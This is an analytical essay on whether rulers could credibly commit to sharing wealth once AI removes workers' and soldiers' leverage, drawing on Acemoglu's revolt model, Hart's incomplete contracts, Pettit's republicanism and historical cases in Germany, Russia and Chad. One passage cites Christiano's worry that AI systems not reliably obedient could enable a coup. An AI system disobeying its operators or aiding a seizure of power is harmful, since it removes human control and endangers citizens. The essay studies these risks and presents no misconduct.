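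Acemoglu's account of colonial history is a warning about outsiders with unchecked force. The same European powers protected property and checked officials in colonies where they settled in large numbers, and built extractive institutions elsewhere. A single religious group, the English Puritans, founded both kinds of colony. Some founded Massachusetts Bay in 1630, and at about the same time others founded a colony on Providence Island in the Caribbean, which adopted slavery at once and lived largely by raiding Spanish ships. Colonisers are a harsh comparison for a guarantor that both sides have invited in, but they show that an enforcer's strength helps citizens only if the enforcer has a reason to use it for them.

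All three arrangements can work without elections, so the claim that only the vote can bind rulers is too strong. But each needs somebody outside the elite with the power to punish cheating. Defenders of devices have to show that rulers can give up this power in one narrow area without losing it elsewhere, while sceptics have to show that the loss will spread. Neither side can settle this from theory, because the answer depends on how much force the enforcer needs. A trustee who controls a bank account abroad needs very little, but an enforcer that must collect taxes from the owners of the country's army needs enough to overthrow them.

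### What a formula leaves out

Even an enforcer beyond the elite's control could enforce only the terms it was given. Hart's work with Sanford Grossman, and later with Moore, began from the observation that real contracts are incomplete. They are vague in places and leave out important things that nobody foresaw. The main question is then who has the right to decide what the contract does not cover. Hart and Grossman called this the residual right of control and identified it with ownership.

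Hart illustrates this with a power company that builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be a problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. The mine's owner can demand a high price for low-ash coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby. A company that foresees this may refuse to depend on the mine, or may buy it first to gain the right to decide which coal it supplies.

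A longer text can still leave gaps. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that American governments' contracts with private prisons go into detail about food, hygiene, health care, work and education, but are seriously incomplete on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A contractor can save money in those areas without breaking any term.

Citizens who accept a transfer formula are in the same position as the power plant. In the example economy, the elite can prevent a revolt by giving each citizen an extra 5.6 per period, either as a fixed sum of money or through a fixed 15% tax. The table, again calculated from Acemoglu's formulas, shows what happens to a citizen's income in first-period prices after two changes the drafters did not foresee. In the first, prices and earnings both double. In the second, the elite's share of total income rises from 50% to 55%, perhaps because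 new machines replace some workers.

| Arrangement | At the start | After prices double | After the elite's share rises to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cash payment | 61.1 | 58.3 | 55.6 |
| Fixed 15% tax | 61.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| The vote | 65.4 | 65.4 | 62.5 |

When prices double, the cash payment loses half its value. A tax set as a percentage avoids this, but the rise in inequality leaves it too low. Voters would raise the tax from 44% to 50%, but nobody can change the rate in the device. Citizens therefore end up with 56.4, less than the 61.1 a revolt would bring them. The vote would still prevent a second revolt, but the formula that prevented the first would not. Citizens under the device would have to wait for another threat state, ten periods away on average, before they could demand new terms.

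Drafters could close these two gaps by linking the payment to prices and the tax rate to the elite's share of income. Somebody would then have to measure both, and decide whether a family trust or a rise in the value of land counts as income. The elite can influence the result without touching the device if they appoint the statisticians. Some needs also do not fit a formula. In an epidemic, a dividend gives people money to spend on doctors but does not determine whether the country trains any.

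Hart acknowledges a theoretical objection to his own approach. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that a cleverly designed contract could make residual control unnecessary, even when the parties cannot describe the future. Suppose only the buyer and seller can observe the seller's cost. The contract can require the seller to report it and let the buyer challenge the report, with a large fine for whoever turns out to be wrong. In theory, both sides then tell the truth and ownership no longer matters. According to VoxEU, this argument is why Hart dropped the theory that made him famous from nearly all of his later work.

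Hart replies that, as far as he knows, nobody has ever written such a contract, and he concludes that people are not as rational as the theory assumes. Between rulers and citizens, Maskin and Tirole's scheme fails for a simpler reason. It needs an enforcer to collect the fines, and rulers who control the courts need not pay them.

The vote gives citizens the residual right of control over government, because an elected parliament can respond to events that no drafter foresaw, such as an epidemic. Hart's theory also implies that this right has a drawback. A mine manager who becomes an employee has less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner can claim part of the gain. Rulers could likewise argue that voters with unlimited control would discourage investment, and that a fixed formula would not. Hart concludes that the best allocation of the right to decide, like that of any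 other good, varies from case to case.

Contracts can also divide this right according to circumstances. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that venture capital investors often gain control of a start-up's board if earnings fall below a set level, and give control back when the firm does well. A device could work the same way, giving citizens the right to vote if their income fell below an agreed floor. But the rulers would have to hand over power just when they least wanted to, so the arrangement would need an enforcer even more than a cash transfer does.

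### Why a good income may not be enough

The citizens in Acemoglu's model care only about income, but many political philosophers would say that real citizens were also bargaining for something else. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defends an idea of freedom as non-domination, which he traces from the Roman republic to the English and American revolutions. On this view, people are free when they are not subject to another's will, even a benevolent one.

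Pettit contrasts this with Isaiah Berlin's view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. Berlin compared the options in a free choice to open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them but happens to leave them open. Nobody has interfered, yet people pass through only because the doorkeeper allows it. In the standard example, a slave whose master never uses the whip is better off than one whose master does, but still has a master. Joseph Priestley, an eighteenth-century English writer, made the same point about light taxes, arguing that the American colonists were in servitude because a Parliament that could take one penny from them could also take their last.

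With a perfect commitment device, rulers could not stop the dividend, however much they wanted to. On this point, citizens would be better protected than Priestley's colonists. But rulers would still decide alone about police powers, schools, trade unions and wars. A larger dividend would give citizens more choices, which rulers could still take away.

Philosophers who share Pettit's general view disagree about what would free citizens from arbitrary power. Frank Lovett has argued for a procedural test, under which power is not arbitrary if effective rules that everybody knows reliably control it. A device that nobody can alter passes this test for the transfer, and would pass it for the police and the courts if its rules covered them too. Pettit favours a democratic test, which requires that the people subject to a power control it themselves. A device fails this test even if its rules are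 excellent, because citizens could not change them.

Critics such as Robert Goodin and Matthew Kramer reply that non-domination is just security against interference. If so, a sufficiently broad and reliable device could supply it, and the objection would again be about incomplete terms and failure rates. Pettit answers that having a kind master differs from having no master, even when interference is equally unlikely. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* also describes a community whose known, non-arbitrary rules regulate life in the smallest detail. Few people would want to live there, so freedom from domination cannot be all that matters.

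In the example economy, the most generous tax the device can impose, 44%, gives each citizen 65.4, while a revolt gives 61.1. If citizens expect to govern themselves after a revolt and value this at more than 4.3 each, about 7% of their income after a revolt, they will rebel against even the best possible device. The vote would still satisfy them, because it brings self-rule as well as 65.4. But if they expect a revolution to produce another set of masters, as it did in Russia after 1917, rebelling offers them only income, which the device can match.

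### The vote under the same tests

Democracy also faces the problem that every enforcer needs another to keep it in line. Rulers who keep control of the army can cancel an election as easily as they can cancel a dividend, and a constitutional court has no soldiers to stop them. Yet some constitutions have lasted for centuries, so promises can hold without a higher power to enforce them. These constitutions survive because enough officials, soldiers and citizens obey them and expect others to do the same.

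Since the vote has no final enforcer either, it must differ from a device in how it affects the balance of force. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, observe that groups with de facto power try to make it last by changing political institutions. The vote makes such power last partly through the parties and unions that grow up around it. A dividend gives people a reason to resist its removal, but no leaders and no occasion to meet.

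Designers could let recipients elect the device's trustees, or hold a yearly assembly with the power to inspect the accounts. Each addition would make the device harder for rulers to break and more like an extension of the vote. In the best version of the argument that only a transfer of power can bind rulers, intermediate arrangements are possible, but only those that give citizens some power of their own will last. Judging how much power citizens need requires comparing how often different arrangements fail, and neither Acemoglu's model nor Hart's can supply those rates.

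The case for the vote also does not hold for every citizen. Elections are worth less where a few families control the candidates, as in the Maharashtra villages where landowners dominated councils chosen in fair elections. A labourer in such a village could reasonably prefer a dividend that the landowners could not stop to a vote under their influence. Pettit could answer that the labourer would still be dominated, but by his own account a labourer with the vote is dominated too, since the landowners control the council. The dividend might even reduce the domination, if it gave the labourer enough to live on without working for them.

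## The case that rulers safe from revolt would promise nothing

The landowners in that village would need a reason to offer a dividend. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the only reason is fear of a revolt. Several writers expect AI to end that fear for good by replacing the workers and soldiers rulers depend on. Rulers would then have no reason to make a promise, even though a device could still hold them to one.

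### Why rulers need people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on income tax gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they raise what its citizens earn. Once AI can do their work more cheaply, Drago and Laine expect governments to tax AI companies instead and lose interest in citizens who add nothing to revenue.

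Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the company-tax share towards these oil figures as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and people still have to pump and guard it.

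Some oil states do spend heavily on their people, and their rulers' fear of revolt may explain why. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend in response to the threats they see to their own survival, and that credible threats of revolt pushed most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

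Drago and Laine doubt that an autocracy with advanced AI would follow Oman's example. They expect such a state to spot nearly every threat early, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. They add that a regime can always return to repression after buying off its people. Conditions in Oman kept improving for four decades under one ruler, which counts somewhat against this last point.

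*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to democracies. States have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and the sociologist Charles Tilly traced the growth of more responsive government to that need. Citizens control the state most visibly through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's dependence on its citizens may matter more. If taxes on AI profits paid for most of what a government did, it would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

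Those citizens might still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people keep good incomes through shares, state transfers or a basic income but lose their influence over the economy. Under "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. A device that paid citizens a fixed share of output could secure good incomes and might prevent absolute disempowerment, but it would not restore their influence.

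Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons may matter even more than replacing workers, because revolutions often succeed when soldiers refuse to fire, and autonomous weapons would not refuse. *Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation and AI-Driven Economic Concentration* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives three examples of such refusals: the French troops of 1789, the Russian soldiers who joined the revolution, and the East German border guards who held their fire when the Berlin Wall fell. According to the preprint, elites have shared wealth because they needed workers and customers, feared revolution, and felt moral or social pressure. AI would weaken all but the last of these reasons, so the preprint predicts that a universal basic income would settle at the lowest level that keeps people quiet.

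The preprint claims that earlier programmes, from Rome's free grain to Bismarck's social insurance, also gave only the minimum needed to prevent revolt. This is hard to test because nobody knows what a smaller programme would have provoked. In Acemoglu's model the claim follows from the assumptions, and the minimum is zero once revolt is impossible.

The historical evidence that fear of revolt brings concessions is reasonable but incomplete. Acemoglu notes that most moves to democracy in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America came amid social unrest. He also discusses a 2012 study by Aidt and Jensen, which tested whether revolutionary threats widened the franchise in Europe. Because unrest and reform may have common causes, they used events in neighbouring countries to isolate the effect of the threat. Acemoglu calls the evidence consistent with his theory but says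 much remains to be done. Galor and Moav offered a rival explanation in 2008, arguing that elites may have widened the franchise as part of a profitable investment in workers' skills. AI that replaced those workers would remove that motive too.

### How a future revolt can enforce a promise today

A reputational promise depends on the elite's fear that citizens will punish a breach at the next opportunity. In his 2026 lectures, Acemoglu works out when that fear is strong enough to make the elite keep its promise, in a model where it can promise one tax rate for periods when revolt is a threat and another for calm periods.

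Suppose the promised tax is the same in every period. A member of the elite has an income of y, and the tax costs them L per period after they get back their equal share of the proceeds. If the elite cheat, each member keeps the whole of y until the next threat state and receives nothing afterwards. The chance that a period passes without a threat is 1 − q, so cheating is worth y/(1 − β(1 − q)) in total. Keeping the promise brings y − L in every period, which is worth (y − L)/(1 − β). The elite will therefore keep paying if

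(y − L)/(1 − β) ≥ y/(1 − β(1 − q)).

This is the incentive condition in Acemoglu's notes, simplified to a single tax rate. It rearranges to

L/y ≤ βq/(1 − β(1 − q)).

The left side is the share of the elite's income that the promise costs them. The right side is the weight they give today to everything after the next threat state, which they would lose by cheating.

In the example economy, with a threat state in one period out of ten, the right side is 47%. The 15% tax that prevents a revolt costs the elite 12% of their income, so they keep paying it. They would even keep paying the 44% tax that voters would choose, which costs them 38%. Citizens in the example would also carry out their threat, because an elite with no reputation left could offer only a bare promise, and they prefer a revolt to that.

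As threat states become rarer, the elite have less to lose by cheating. The table applies Acemoglu's formulas to the example, assuming that the elite pay the full 44% tax in every threat state. The second column shows the highest calm-period tax the elite would keep paying, and the third shows the lowest that would keep citizens from revolting.

| Chance that a period is a threat state | Highest calm-period tax the elite would keep paying | Calm-period tax needed to prevent revolt |
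|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 12% |
| 5% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 18% | 13% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 13% |
| 1% | 10% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 13% |

The promise fails when threat states occur in fewer than about 1.4% of periods. As the chance of a threat approaches zero, so does the tax the elite would pay in calm periods.

That limit depends on how patient the rulers are. If β were 0.97 instead of 0.9, the elite would keep up a steady 15% tax even if threats came only once in about 230 periods, instead of once in 64. A ruling family that expects to pass on its position is therefore more likely to keep its promises than a general who expects a coup next year.

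AI could also end rulers' fear of revolt without making unrest rarer. Revolts in the model always succeed, but suppose that a failed one permanently cost each citizen a tenth of their income. A citizen who has 55.6 without transfers would then average 61.1 after a successful revolt and 50 after a failed one, so citizens would revolt only if they had at least an even chance of winning. Surveillance and drones that pushed the chance below half would end the transfers.

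### The period in which a device matters

A commitment device can change the outcome only when citizens can revolt today but will seldom be able to later. In the example, "seldom" means less than once in 72 periods. If threats of revolt come often, reputation already enforces the promise and nobody needs a device. If revolt is impossible now and will stay impossible, nobody will agree to set one up.

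People would be in this position if they could still strike or refuse orders but their children could not. The danger to rulers may even peak during this transition. If machines replaced enough workers to raise the elite's share of income in the example from 50% to 60%, even giving citizens the vote would not prevent a revolt that destroyed 45% of output. Citizens would have their strongest motive to revolt while human soldiers could still decide whether a revolt succeeded.

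The device therefore has to be in place before the threat ends and keep working afterwards. Rulers have no reason to adopt it in a calm period, because a perfect device would cost each member of the elite 61 per period from the start, while waiting costs them nothing until a threat arrives.

Once a threat arrives, an elite that expects it to be the last has more reason to resist than one that expects regular unrest. If it were the last, the elite would need only one period of repression. Even if repression consumed all their income in that period, each member would average 450, against 439 with the device. A longer crisis would make them more willing to sign. With repression taking half their income in each period of unrest, they would resist if they expected two such periods but sign if they expected three or more.

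Rulers can also stall without violence. Citizens who expect a device later may settle for a payment now, just as citizens who expect the vote at the next crisis may settle for transfers in this one. Rulers could appoint a commission, publish a draft and pay a generous dividend while the talks went on. If AI then made the next crisis impossible, the citizens would have given up their last chance to revolt for a few payments. They would find it hard to set a deadline for the device, because rulers are likely to know better than they do how soon the army could operate without soldiers.

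Citizens would also have to examine who controls the device. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay, argues that a citizen's share in an AI company guarantees nothing if a handful of people control the AI. The essay suggests giving everyone a share of that control, such as part of a cryptographic key that the AI would require before it obeyed any order. The key would have to let large numbers of people block an order without letting one person paralyse the country, and the essay offers no design that does both.

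### Committing to repression instead

Any enforcer strong enough to make the elite pay could also make citizens obey, and in the model the elite decide which to build.

Rulers who threaten repression have a commitment problem of their own. Crushing a revolt is expensive, and when one comes, they or their soldiers may lose the will to do it. If rulers could instruct AI systems in advance to put down every revolt, and citizens believed that nobody would cancel the order, no one would revolt and the rulers would never bear the cost of the violence. In the example, each member of the elite would keep the full 500 instead of the 439 they would have with a perfect device. They would prefer automated repression as long as building and maintaining it cost less than 12% of their income, or about 6% of the country's output.

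Technology that lowered the cost of repression, or deterred citizens so well that rulers never had to repress them, would make force more attractive just as commitment devices became possible. That would weaken the argument that a device could bring redistribution to countries whose rulers would otherwise choose force.

Rulers would also be taking a risk, because they would depend on whoever built the system. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in the discussion that follows *The benevolence of the butcher*, points out that an army can check a physical weapon much more easily than an AI product. He thinks that unless developers can make AI systems reliably obedient, armies could not use them without risking a coup. A ruler who doubts the machines may still need human soldiers, and would fear revolt for as long as they were needed.

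### Better tools for citizens

The same arithmetic is somewhat encouraging for citizens, because occasional threats of revolt are enough to sustain a reputational promise. In the example, the promise holds if threats increase from one period in a hundred to one in fifty. In the table, that increase raises the calm-period tax that the elite would keep paying from 10% to 18%, above the 13% that citizens need.

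AI might supply such an increase. Christiano observes that violent revolutions are rare partly because they require many people to break the law together, and that AI may make this easier to coordinate, which he sees as a problem for law enforcement. In Acemoglu's model, the same ability to coordinate would help enforce rulers' promises, and citizens might never have to use it. Translation, secure communication and tools that show people how many others would join a strike could all make citizens' threat last longer.

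In a crisis, rulers might even gain by leaving citizens these tools, because they could then make a believable promise of transfers and give up far less than they would by extending the vote. After the crisis they would want to take the tools away, so the outcome would depend on whether banning a communications network is harder than cancelling a dividend. Drago and Laine would expect the state to prevail, because the AI that helps people organise also helps the police watch them. Neither they nor Christiano offers evidence on which effect is larger.

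### Whether rulers might give without fear

The model's elite care only about their own income. If they valued citizens' welfare even slightly, they might share wealth once doing so cost them little. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander suggests that AI might make society so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, would let even the poor live like kings. If output grew a hundredfold and the elite took nearly all the growth, doubling every citizen's original income would cost only about 0.5% of output.

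Under the incentive condition above, even rulers who act only from fear would keep a promise that cost 0.5% of their income if threats came as rarely as once in about 1,800 periods. However, the citizens in the model would reject the offer for as long as they could revolt, because a revolution would bring them half or more of a vast economy. Real people may be easier to satisfy. One contributor to the discussion of the butcher essay argues that people with reasonable material security would not risk their lives for an improvement that might turn out to be a tyranny. If so, a small dividend could prevent a revolt, but it would also weaken the threat that made rulers pay it.

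Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the damage, but reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. They also warn against relying on any arrangement that leaves people without power. Their warning about power is stronger than the one about greed. Many rich people give money away, but the giving lasts only as long as they, and later their heirs, want to continue it. Altruistic rulers who did not trust their successors would therefore have a good reason to set up a commitment device even if they faced no threat of revolt, a case the fear argument leaves out.

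Competition among elites might also lead them to share, but they will compete for people only if people are useful to them. Alexander imagines wealthy founders of space colonies offering better living conditions to attract settlers. On Earth, rival politicians or rich states could compete for supporters in a similar way. Drago and Laine think competition would instead discourage sharing, because a state that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind one that did not.

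They support this with a historical example from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite could dominate the battlefield, and power became concentrated. Iron later armed much more of the population, and power and wealth spread more widely. Competition between states favored whichever form of society fought best with the weapons of the time. If AI weapons need few people, competition would give rulers less reason to please their citizens, although rulers might still court people for prestige, company or legitimacy.

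Existing democracies could also act before citizens lose their leverage. Their citizens already hold de jure power, so they would not have to threaten anyone to win concessions. Christiano argues that taxing AI companies would not mean relying on benevolence, because states collect taxes by force and voters control the state. He thinks a democracy in which labour had no economic value would still be much more stable than historical monarchies, and he doubts that workers' share of income is what mainly sustains American democracy. He also points out that owners of capital depend on formal power, because they mostly hold legal title and the expectation that the police will enforce it. AI systems that reliably followed orders would strengthen formal authority, including a government's authority over companies.

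Other contributors reply that a human army protects voters partly because plotters have to recruit many people, any of whom may report the plot. A single person in full control of an AI army could seize power without that risk. Christiano agrees that coups would become easier if fewer people had to go along with them, and concludes that democracies would need stronger formal checks to replace the informal ones. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that elected governments would build such checks, because companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

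The record of oil-rich countries gives some support to acting early. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and its national fund now holds over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse. However, few countries start out as democratic as Norway did, and Drago and Laine note that global freedom declined in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

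*Position* draws the same lesson about timing and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. Parliament could repeal such a tax, so a law made while people still have leverage would have to survive later governments with less to fear from breaking it.

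## Whether governments have kept wealth-sharing promises they could break

Governments have made promises under pressure that their successors could break, though no ruler has yet set up a device that nobody could alter. Rulers have put pensions into law, given peasants seats in local assemblies, sent oil money through a London bank account, fixed a currency by statute and written a formula for a public dividend. Each promise became inconvenient to somebody with the power to change it. The relevant facts in each case are what the rulers promised, what was supposed to hold them to it, how long the promise lasted and who ended it.

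### Insurance for German workers

Between 1883 and 1889 Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, got the Reichstag, the parliament, to pass three laws insuring industrial workers against sickness, accidents, and disability and old age. Workers paid two thirds of the sickness contributions and employers paid the rest. Employers alone paid for accident insurance. Workers and employers split the pension contributions equally, and the state added 50 marks a year to each pension. Old-age pensions began at 70. Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from the socialists, whose organisations and newspapers he had persuaded the Reichstag to ban in 1878.

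Acemoglu and Robinson count Germany as support for their theory because near-constant pressure from unions and socialists made the elite's promises believable. In *Crisis without Collapse*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Ova (2026) cites Bismarck as a ruler who understood that an elite should redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires, but gives no evidence that he redistributed that amount. Bismarck also had to bargain over the terms, and in 1881 the Reichstag removed the state's contribution from his first accident insurance bill.

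Germany is an imperfect example of benefits without power, because workers already had some de jure power: men over 25 had been able to vote for the Reichstag since the empire began in 1871. That power was limited, because the chancellor answered to the emperor and not to parliament. Prussia, by far the largest state, also elected its own parliament under a system that sorted voters into three classes by the tax they paid and gave each class equal weight. Defenders of the theory can therefore say that the men who held real power had not shared it. But the insurance laws needed a Reichstag majority to pass and would have needed one to be repealed. Repeal would have been difficult after 1890, because the Social Democrats won more votes than any other party. Germany may show that benefits can replace the vote, or that a weak vote is enough to protect benefits.

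Bismarck's insurance lasted far longer than the threat of revolt that produced it. Ova calculates that after a sharp fall in living standards, revolt is possible for roughly four to nine years, until people get used to being poorer. The insurance survived the fall of the monarchy in 1918, the Nazi dictatorship and the division of Germany, and its successors still pay benefits. No outside party enforced it. Workers had paid contributions and regarded the benefits as theirs. They also had two thirds of the votes on the boards of the local sickness funds, where many Social Democrats and trade unionists found paid work. The scheme therefore gave its beneficiaries leaders and regular meetings, which a dividend does not.

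Bismarck's pension insurance survived, but its value was less stable. The inflation of 1923 wiped out the pension funds' reserves, and Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut benefits by emergency decree in the early 1930s. In 1934 the Nazi government took away the workers' role in running the funds but kept the insurance. West Germany's elected parliament raised pensions steeply in 1957 and tied them to wages, which Bismarck's drafters had not done.

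Rulers kept their promise of benefits for 35 years, but many workers still wanted more political power. Social Democrats won over a third of the vote in 1912, and workers marched for equal suffrage in Prussia, which they obtained only after military defeat and revolution in 1918. This fits Pettit's view that people bargain for more than income, although the benefits might have satisfied workers for longer without the war.

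### Pensions for the people a regime needs

In *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2017), the political scientists Carl Henrik Knutsen and Magnus Rasmussen looked for the German pattern across the world. They assembled new data on welfare programmes in 140 countries, going back to the 1880s. They compared autocracies with democracies and examined whether autocracies with old-age pension programmes were less likely to break down than those without.

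Knutsen and Rasmussen found that autocracies were no less likely than democracies to have pension programmes, but their programmes covered fewer people. Autocracies with pensions were also less likely to break down. They describe these pensions as club goods, which are benefits that the provider can restrict to chosen members. They argue that pensions solve a commitment problem between a ruler and the groups that keep him in power, because a promise of future income is more believable when it is made through a pension than through a bonus.

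A ruler can pay a bonus one year and drop it the next, but a pension law may be harder to abandon. It creates an office and a list of members, and many people arrange their lives around the payment. Cutting the pension angers all of them at once, which makes it easier for them to act together.

The study is better evidence than the story of any single country, but Knutsen and Rasmussen measured whether regimes survived, not whether they kept their promises. A regime can survive while inflation erodes the value of the pensions it promised. Stability could also lead to pensions as well as result from them, because a government that expects to last, and has the tax offices and records to run a pension scheme, is more likely to start one.

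Who the promises cover matters even more for the device view. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite must buy off a poor majority, but autocratic pensions go first to the groups whose desertion could bring the regime down. These groups resemble the captains in Myerson's theory, who can punish a ruler directly. Rulers' ability to commit to the groups they depend on is therefore little evidence that they could commit to everyone else.

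The kind of autocracy also matters. Review of Democracy's *Authoritarian Welfare States* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng, who argues that single-party regimes are particularly likely to expand welfare because they rely on broader coalitions. The review also criticises writers who count cheap credit as social policy, such as the loans that Turkey's government directed through the banks before the 2023 election. Loans like these buy support now and involve no promise about later years, so their popularity with autocrats is not evidence that autocrats can bind themselves.

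### Fewer seats for rebellious districts in Russia

Alexander II of Russia promised reform to serfs, who were outside the ruling coalition. In 1856 he argued that the state should abolish serfdom before the peasants did so by revolt. His emancipation law of 1861 freed the serfs at once but left the division of the land largely to the local nobility, who stood to lose from the reform and arranged the terms in their own favour. Unrest among former serfs then rose sharply.

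In 1864 the Russian government gave peasants some say in local government by creating elected assemblies, called zemstvos, that could levy taxes and spend them on schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats in each district went to rural landowners, owners of urban property and peasant communities. Peasants received about 40% of the seats overall and a majority in only eight of 365 districts. They benefited even from a minority of seats. The economic historian Steven Nafziger found that assemblies with more peasant members spent more on public services and taxed the nobility more heavily.

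Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) tested Acemoglu and Robinson's theory using differences between districts in how many seats peasants received. Their paper, *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, was published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2018. Most theories of reform imply that rulers give more representation to groups that can organise easily, but Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that these groups get less, as in their reading of Germany.

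Dower and colleagues extend the model so that the elite can choose any degree of representation. They simplify it by assuming that taxation wastes nothing and that whoever controls policy can take all the income. The smallest share of control that prevents a revolt, which is also the share the elite choose, is then

ρ = 1 − μ/(β(1 − q)).

Here ρ is the chance that the majority controls policy in any period, and the other symbols mean the same as in the example economy. If a revolt destroys 45% of output and β is 0.9, the majority controls policy 44% of the time when threats come in one period out of ten, 29% when they come in three out of ten, and never when they come in half of all periods.

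Dower and colleagues measured the threat using a chronicle of peasant disturbances that Soviet historians compiled in the 1960s. For each district, they calculated the share of years from 1851 to 1863 with at least one disturbance, which averaged about 30%. In a simple comparison, peasants received a slightly smaller share of seats in more rebellious districts. Their share was about one percentage point lower in a district at the 75th percentile of unrest than in one at the 25th.

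The chronicle misses many disturbances and includes some that caused no concern, and such errors tend to hide a real effect. Dower and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which isolate the part of unrest that comes from some outside cause. That cause must not affect the result in any other way. One cause they used was the share of serfs in a district's population in 1858, which depended partly on land that tsars had granted to nobles generations earlier. The other was religious polarisation, because the state relied on clergy to keep order and this worked less well where several large faiths competed. In both cases they allowed for distance from Moscow, soil, population, town size and whether the district contained a provincial capital.

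With serfdom as the outside cause, the same move from a quiet district to a restless one cuts the peasants' share of seats from nearly a majority (48.3%) to 38.5%. Using religious polarisation instead gives estimates of similar size but with much wider margins of error. The serfdom result holds when Dower and colleagues count only large disturbances, use only secret-police records, or compare districts within the same province.

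The result depends on serfdom affecting seats only through unrest. This would not hold if officials gave former serfs fewer seats because they thought them less fit to govern. Dower and colleagues reply that the government saw all peasants as one group, and the result barely changes when they control for the number of village schools, a rough measure of education. Individual districts also fit the pattern. In Solikamsk, where peasants had a history of large protests, the authorities gave the landed gentry more seats than it had eligible nobles to fill. In two quiet districts of Kazan province with similar numbers of nobles, they let the peasants dominate.

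So far, this supports Acemoglu and Robinson. Their theory also implies that rebellious peasants should have got something in place of the missing seats. Unrest should have raised public spending most in districts with no assembly (zemstvo), where transfers were the only way to calm people. Dower and colleagues tested this using the number of rural schools opened between 1860 and 1880 in 488 districts, about a quarter of which had no zemstvo. Contrary to the prediction, more unrest went with fewer new schools, and the effect was stronger in districts without a zemstvo.

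Their preferred explanation is that officials feared peasants would use the assemblies to organise. They also suggest that the central government, which paid for the troops, gave local nobles more seats in rebellious areas so that the nobles would keep order themselves. Either way, peasants who could threaten revolt often got less power without getting more benefits. This is evidence against the idea that citizens' readiness to revolt can sustain rulers' promises by itself, but it is not conclusive. Schools were only one kind of benefit, and the districts without assemblies differed in other ways. Many were in western borderlands where Polish nobles held local power.

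The promise of seats rested only on an imperial statute, which stood unchanged for 26 years. In 1890, long after the unrest of the 1860s had passed, the government of Alexander III rewrote the law and gave peasants fewer seats. In this respect Russia followed the model closely, since the rulers took back part of a concession in a calm period.

### A lender as enforcer in Chad

Chadians, unlike the Germans and the Russians, had an enforcer beyond their rulers' reach. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to support a pipeline that would carry oil from southern Chad to the coast of Cameroon, at a total cost of about $4 billion. ExxonMobil, which led the companies behind the project, had made the Bank's involvement a precondition, according to Global Greengrants Fund (2008). This gave the Bank an unusual chance to set terms before any oil flowed.

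The World Bank's main condition for supporting the Chad-Cameroon oil pipeline was a law, which Chad passed in 1999, on how the government would spend its oil royalties and dividends. Most of the money had to go to education, health, rural development and similar purposes. *Bank pulls out of disastrous Chad-Cameroon pipeline*, by the campaign group Halifax Initiative, gives the share as 82%, while Security Council Report's *Chad/CAR* gives it as 80%. A tenth of the revenue was to go into a fund for future generations. The oil companies paid the money into an account at a London bank, and a supervisory board with members from outside the government had to approve spending from it. The Bank also appointed an international advisory group in 2001, which advised both the Bank and the governments, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel.

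On paper, Chad's oil-revenue arrangement with the World Bank was close to the outside guarantor that sceptics of commitment devices ask for. It had a legal rule, an account abroad, a local watchdog and a lender that could punish cheating. Chad received its first oil revenue in 2003. In December 2005 its parliament changed the law to abolish the fund for future generations, give the government more freedom over spending, and add security to the list of priority sectors. domain-b's *World Bank calls-off Chad oil deal* (2008) reports that the Bank had urged Chad not to make these changes. The Bank suspended its loans and froze the account.

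The freeze had some effect. Chad threatened to halt its oil exports, but in 2006 the two sides signed a new agreement that again reserved money for the poor. According to the Bank's own statement, reprinted in Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008), the government still did not spend enough on the poor. Chad paid off its remaining debt on the project on 5 September 2008, and the Bank announced its withdrawal four days later.

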